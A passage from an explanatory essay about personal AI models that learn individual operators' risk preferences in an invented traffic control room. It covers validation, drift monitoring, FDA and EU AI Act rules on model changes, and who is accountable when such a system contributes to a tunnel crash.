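| Proposals to check per update | 500 | 500 to 1,000 | up to 10,000 |
| Time to collect enough choices to detect a 10-point fall in accuracy | under a week | under a week for the shared part, 14 weeks for one setting | 14 weeks |
| Model versions per year | 12 | 12, plus a log of settings | 240 |
| Expected occurrences per year of a one-in-1,000 failure | 10 | 10 if the fault is in the shared part | 0.5 per model |

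**Validation before use.** When each operator's only setting is a weight, the number of safety checks doesn't depend on the number of operators. The gap between two plans' scores changes linearly with the weight, so a plan that wins at both 50 and 70 also wins at every weight in between. The designer has to check a second plan only when the winners at 50 and 70 differ. Separate neural networks don't allow this shortcut, because two networks that agree on 499 incidents may still disagree on the 500th. However, proving that each operator benefits takes as many judgements for a setting as for a separate network.

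**Monitoring for drift.** In slides on regulating medical AI, Paulsen, a digital health official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes agency officials' view that AI performance should be monitored where people use it. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 137 choices. Twenty operators using a shared model supply these within a week, while one operator takes 14 weeks. In the earlier example, operators' views changed substantially over about the same period, from January to April. Running 20 separate checks at the 5% level would also produce about one false alarm per round. However, pooling everyone's choices could hide a change that affects only one person.

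After an incident, an investigator needs to know which model was running and which data went into it. With separate models, the organisation has to keep 240 versions a year and be able to restore any of them. If the operators differ only in a setting, it can keep 12 versions a year and record who had which setting when. An update to the shared part can still change what the settings do. If the designer learned the scoring directions from data, as Eldagla and colleagues did, the same settings may produce different proposals after retraining. The designer then has to refit or recheck all 20 settings.

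An operator who handles 500 incidents a year has about a 39% chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 situation at least once in that year, so a model fitted only to that person's choices may have no example of it. If a model handles 500 incidents without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3/n, where n is the number of incidents. Ten thousand incidents without a failure would lower that limit to 0.03%. Faults in a shared model show up sooner because everyone uses it, but a fault can also affect all 20 operators before anybody finds it.

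**Shift handover.** If an operator goes off duty while the system is holding traffic, and the system switches straight away to the model of the colleague taking over, it may release the traffic even though nothing about the incident has changed. Two randomly chosen operators from the room have stable views on opposite sides about half the time for a cut-off of 60, about 27% of the time for a cut-off of 52, and 1% for a cut-off of 40. The system could keep the current plan until the new operator has reviewed it, then show what would change under their setting.

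Operators who work together need to anticipate what the system will do for their colleagues. If they share one model, they can learn how it behaves. With personal settings, the screen could show how much weight each colleague's settings give to safety, which would make differences fairly easy to anticipate. With separate networks, a supervisor would have to learn how all 20 networks behave, and an explanation on screen may not help much.

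Cornelis and colleagues prove that personalising can make explanations worse even if accuracy stays the same. In one example, a model diagnoses pneumonia perfectly from chest X-rays. Adding the patient's white blood cell count changes none of the diagnoses, but the explanation now attributes them to both the X-ray and the count, so a doctor can't easily tell which one determined the result. Designers should therefore test explanations separately from accuracy, for example by asking colleagues to predict the system's next proposal for a given operator and comparing how well they do with the shared and personal versions.

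### Changing a medical device in the United States

Regulators have to decide how much a manufacturer may change an AI system after approval without another review. For medical devices, the FDA uses a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Its current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025.

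The December 2024 text explains how a plan works. According to the FDA, it should contain:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The recommendations cover changes that software makes automatically and changes that involve human review. If a change would normally require a new application, the manufacturer can make it without one as long as it follows the authorised plan.

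Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, adds that the manufacturer should specify how often changes may occur and whether they are global (the same on every device) or local (different between devices or places of use). Separate models for individual clinicians would be local changes. The FDA doesn't rule these out, but the planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable. The manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that isn't in the plan or that fails the plan's acceptance criteria. The guidance is not binding, although it rests on a provision in US law.

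Suppose a manufacturer sells a triage system that adjusts to each clinician's attitude to risk. Its plan could allow a weight between 50 and 70, limit updates to one a month, and require the system to pass the same 500 safety cases at both ends of the range. It could also return a clinician to the shared weight if monitoring finds a problem. The plan would then cover moving one clinician from 60 to 68, but not replacing the shared model with a separate network for each clinician. That replacement would probably require a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

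The acceptance criteria need to be achievable with the available data. If the manufacturer promised to prove a 3-point gain for every clinician before changing their setting, each clinician would have to supply about 1,300 judgements. A safety standard for every permitted setting is more practical, because the manufacturer can test the settings against it before any clinician uses the system.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

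The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a similar distinction between planned and unplanned changes. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

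The invented control room could fall under these rules because the Act treats AI safety components used in managing road traffic as high-risk. If the provider documented and assessed the range from 50 to 70 before release, moving an operator's weight from 60 to 68 should not be a substantial modification. If the employer later trained 20 separate networks on its operators' choices, and the provider had not planned for this, the change would very likely be a substantial modification if it affected compliance. The employer could then also take on the provider's legal duties.

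Many cases between these two are harder to classify. For example, a provider might document a method for updating personal models but not the models the method will produce. Whether this is enough may depend on how tightly the documentation limits those models. *Article 96* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification. The Commission's AI Office was still developing them as of June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

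The rules also don't apply directly to every operator's system. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act with amendments up to July 2026, shows that only a few articles apply to high-risk AI in products regulated under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include laws on rail equipment and drones. So the designer of an intent model for drone crews would have to check aviation law to find out which changes need a new approval.

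## Who is accountable when operators have different models

A regulator may approve every planned change to a system, but somebody must still answer for what the system does in a particular incident. A person is accountable for a decision if they are able and obliged to explain it, correct it and bear its consequences. Legal liability is narrower and mostly concerns who has to pay for harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to explain.

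Accountability can be divided among different people. An operator may be able to explain a decision but lack the authority to change the model behind it, and an employer may compensate an injured driver without finding out why the system acted as it did.

### One decision and the people behind it

Suppose a lorry stalls in a tunnel at night in the invented control room. The incident has a cut-off of 62, so the system proposes holding traffic if the weight on safety is above that and letting it past the lorry otherwise. The night operator's personal model has learned a weight of 52 from their past choices, so the system proposes letting traffic past, and the operator accepts. A car hits the lorry, injuring two people. A colleague whose model has a weight of 68 had gone off duty an hour earlier, and for that colleague the system would have proposed holding the traffic.

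The manager had approved the learning method and a weight range of 50 to 70 in January. A routine update in April set the weight to 52.

| Person | Part in the decision | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Night operator | Made the choices that trained the model, and accepted the proposal | The developer, whose software turned those choices into a rule |
| Developer | Wrote the software that learns the weights | The operator, whose choices the software copied |
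| Manager | Approved the method and the range, but never saw the weight of 52 | The developer, who tested the method, and the operator, who could have refused |
| Employer | Bought the system, trained the staff and set the size of the night shift | The manager, who approved the models, and the operator, who was on duty |

Each of these replies is partly true. The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined the same difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He calls it the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, and Thompson argues that both responses distort what responsibility means. In the control room, either the manager would take the blame even for faults that no manager could have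 found, or everyone would share it equally and nobody would have to change anything in particular.

Thompson prefers to judge each person by causal and volitional criteria. Roughly, a person is responsible if their actions or omissions contributed to the outcome and they were not acting under compulsion or in ignorance. By these criteria, the night operator and the manager can both be responsible, for different things. The operator contributed by accepting the proposal, but if the screen showed only a plan, they may not have known that the plan depended on an unusually low weight. The manager had the time and authority to check what the system would do near the bottom of the permitted range, and contributed by never doing so.

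In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing, summarised in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019): many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Personal models raise at least two of these barriers. They add the operator to the many people who made the software, and they make it harder to say what a bug is, because software that accurately learns a bad priority is working as designed.

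### When the operator absorbs the blame

Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and this person absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running.

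In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The machine's operators could not have known it had malfunctioned. The press also didn't report the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and gets immediate publicity. The tunnel crash would probably be this kind of accident,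 and the operator had a button that would have stopped it.

A personal model gives others one more reason to blame the operator, because the employer can argue that the system only did what this person would have done. But the operator didn't decide which past choices the software learned from, how it generalised from them to a stalled lorry, or where the cut-off was.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose well-known accidents, so her cases show that operators can take the blame for automated systems but not how often they do. None of the systems involved had learned from an individual operator.

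### The argument that personal models fragment accountability

The argument has three premises:

1. The system treats like cases differently depending on who is on duty.
2. Nobody reviewed the particular model that made the decision.
3. The operator never stated the rule that the model learned.

According to the argument, if all three are true, nobody can properly explain the decision to the injured people, so nobody is fully accountable for it.

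Personal models can lead to unequal treatment of drivers. With a cut-off of 62, about 40% of the operators' models would hold the traffic and 60% would release it, so a driver's protection depends on who is on shift. That would also be true without an AI system, because operators already disagree. The table shows how often operators would handle the same incident in two different ways, assuming that they always accept the system's proposals and that each personal model has learned its operator's exact stable view.

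| How the room decides | Two different operators | One operator on two days |
|---|---|---|
| Operators decide unaided | 50% | 43% |
| Personal models | 48% | 0% |
| Shared model | 0% | 0% |

Personal models preserve nearly all of the inconsistency between operators but remove the inconsistency within each operator's own decisions. They don't create the unequal treatment, so it is a better argument for a common standard than against personalising in particular. But an employer that has never measured its operators' priorities might not know how much they differ, while one that runs 20 models has a list of the weights and has decided to use them, so it can no longer plead ignorance.

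Whether anyone has reviewed the model depends on its design. If the operators' models differ only in one weight, the manager can compare the system's plans at both ends of the permitted range. This would have shown, before the crash, that the system releases traffic past a stalled lorry at a weight of 50 but not at 70. If each operator had a separate network, the manager would have to approve 240 versions a year, nearly one every working day, and could hardly examine them before signing them off.

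The operator never stated the rule, but nobody stated the shared model's rule either, since software calculated its weight of 60 from everyone's choices. How easily an operator can disown a learned weight depends partly on how many of their judgements it is based on. If partial pooling puts the night operator at 52 after twelve judgements, the chance that their real view is above the cut-off of 62 is about 1 in 160. After two judgements it would be about 1 in 16, and the operator could more plausibly say that the model was wrong about their view.

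Even an accurate estimate of an operator's priorities doesn't show that the operator consented to the system acting on them. The operator may have released traffic on past nights because a supervisor complained about queues. They might never have agreed to prioritise shorter queues as a standing rule, especially one the system would apply to incidents they had not yet seen.

The argument is therefore strongest against separate networks that learn from operators' choices and that nobody inspects, and much weaker against a single visible weight that both the operator and the manager have approved.

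### The case for individual models

Defenders of individual models can reply that operators may find a shared average harder to answer for. If the operators form two clusters, at 52 and 68, the shared weight of 60 matches nobody's intent. When the system releases traffic past the lorry, the cautious operators consider the decision wrong, while the others agree with it but would have set the weight lower. None of them can defend 60 as their own priority, so they can only report that the software calculated it.

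With an individual model and a good record, an investigator can trace the weight of 52 to a named person. After the crash, the investigator could show the night operator the choices behind that number and ask about them. The operator might hold a considered view, have a gap in training or have misunderstood the display, and each needs a different correction. The manager could then change that operator's weight without changing the other 19.

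The records are also useful before anything goes wrong. A list of 20 weights would show the manager a disagreement otherwise hidden in thousands of separate choices. Without it, the employer might learn only after an accident that more than half of its staff would let traffic past a stalled lorry.

This reply works well against an average that nobody examined, but less well against a standard the organisation chose deliberately. The invented organisation had an official weight of 65. The table applies each design to the tunnel incident.

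| | Personal model | Fitted average | Official standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on safety | 52 | 60 | 65 |
| Proposal | Release | Release | Hold |
| Who can give reasons for the weight | The operator, if they have seen and endorsed it | Nobody | Whoever set it |
| Who can correct it | Whoever controls that operator's setting | The developer, by refitting the model | The organisation |

The official standard is easier to answer for because the person who chose 65 can explain which risks they considered and why they accepted them. The standard happens to prevent this crash, but it would release the traffic in an incident with a cut-off of 66. If that ended badly, the person could still give the same explanation.

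The personal model can match this only if the operator has seen the weight, understands its effects and can change it. Otherwise the operator can explain 52 no better than anyone else, and a record with their name on it mainly helps other people to blame them. Both sides of the argument therefore depend on whether somebody with the power to change the weight knew about and approved it. The number of models matters because one number is easier to review in this way than 20 numbers, and far easier than 20 networks.

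### Remedies and what each leaves unsolved

The organisation can set common limits that no individual setting may cross. The range of 50 to 70 would not have prevented the crash, because the setting of 52 is inside it. A limit on actions would have worked better, such as a rule that the system never releases traffic past a stalled vehicle until a camera confirms that the next lane is clear. The person who wrote the rule can answer for it, and it applies on every shift. But nobody can write such a rule for every kind of incident, and settings can still differ within the limits.

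Each operator could review their weight, see what the system would have done with it in ten past incidents, and sign a short statement of the priority in words. This addresses the objection that the operator never stated the rule. But one signature is weak evidence, because these operators' answers vary by 16 points from one occasion to the next. The night operator might sign for 64 when the model has learned 52, and the two weights lead to opposite plans in the tunnel. The organisation has to decide in advance which weight applies, and could use the more cautious one until it has resolved the difference.

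A signature can also shift blame onto the operator, particularly if refusing to sign would harm their career. A manager should therefore sign as well, to confirm that the organisation accepts the priority.

**Logs that reproduce the model.** To rerun the tunnel decision, an investigator would need:

- the traffic and camera data that the system had at the time;
- the version of the software;
- the operator's weight at that moment, and the choices the software had calculated it from;
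- the proposal, the operator's response and how long the response took.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU AI Act, recommends giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model. With such records, the investigator could establish that the system released the traffic because the weight was 52 and would have held it at 65. The log can't settle whether 52 was acceptable. It is also a detailed record of an employee's judgement. Operators who expect their employer to use it against them may start choosing more defensively, and the model will learn that too.

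The organisation can name one person to answer for all 20 variants. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often treat an organisation chart as proof of oversight. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the control room, the owner would need the power to return any operator to the shared weight without waiting for the developer.

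Having an owner makes it harder for people to blame one another, but the owner can become a crumple zone too. Making someone answer for 240 networks a year that they have no time to examine is the kind of hierarchical blame that Thompson criticises. The owner also can't answer for the employer's decision to personalise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by a researcher named Green to move oversight from individuals to institutions. The institution would have to justify and evaluate the system, and the decision to use it would go through democratic review. This would make the employer give its reasons before an accident, though it wouldn't determine who answers for a single night's decision.

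Only the limits and the owner's review could reliably have prevented the tunnel crash. The signed priorities might have prevented it if the exercise had made the operator or the manager reconsider. The logs would have helped mostly after the crash, but without them nobody could tell whether the other three had worked.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these remedies compulsory for high-risk systems, but its articles on logs, human oversight and deployers' duties don't mention personal models. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, which in the control room is the employer.

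The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include managing road traffic, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products. If a type of system is already on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Where public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

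The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system that only improves efficiency or convenience and doesn't affect safety no longer counts as one. A system still counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, so the control-room system probably counts.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. The Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a result. It doesn't expressly require a traffic system to record whose model was running, but a regulator might well expect it to, because an employer could hardly monitor 20 personal models without that information.

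Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Six months may be too short for personal models. If the night operator's weight had drifted for a year before the crash, an investigator would need the older records to see how and when it changed.

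According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system proposes.

Personal models make automation bias harder to notice, because a proposal based on an operator's own habits will usually look right to that operator. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and argues that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. In the control room, the context includes night-shift staffing and pressure to clear queues, which the employer, not the provider, controls.

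**Deployers' duties.** The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what the employer must do. It has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider;
- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
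- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

These duties don't fit personal models well. Article 26 doesn't prevent an employer from assigning the night operator to oversee a model that learned from that same operator. Even a competent, trained operator may miss the model's errors because they would make the same ones. A second overseer who reviews a sample of each operator's decisions would be a better check.

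It is also unclear how much the employer would have to suspend. If the fault is in one operator's weight, returning that person to the shared weight might remove the risk. But Article 26 refers to suspending "that system", and an authority could decide that all 20 models belong to it. The employer must also tell operators that they will be subject to a high-risk system, but the article doesn't expressly entitle them to see the weight the system has learned from them. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Article 26, which could settle such questions.

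If the employer changes the system so much that it takes on the provider's duties, the 2026 regulation requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This should make it harder for either company to claim that only the other one understood the model. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

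Few of the Act's articles apply directly to aviation. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including logging and human oversight, into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. It doesn't have to do the same for the deployers' duties in Article 26, so aviation law would have to determine what an employer owes its air traffic controllers.
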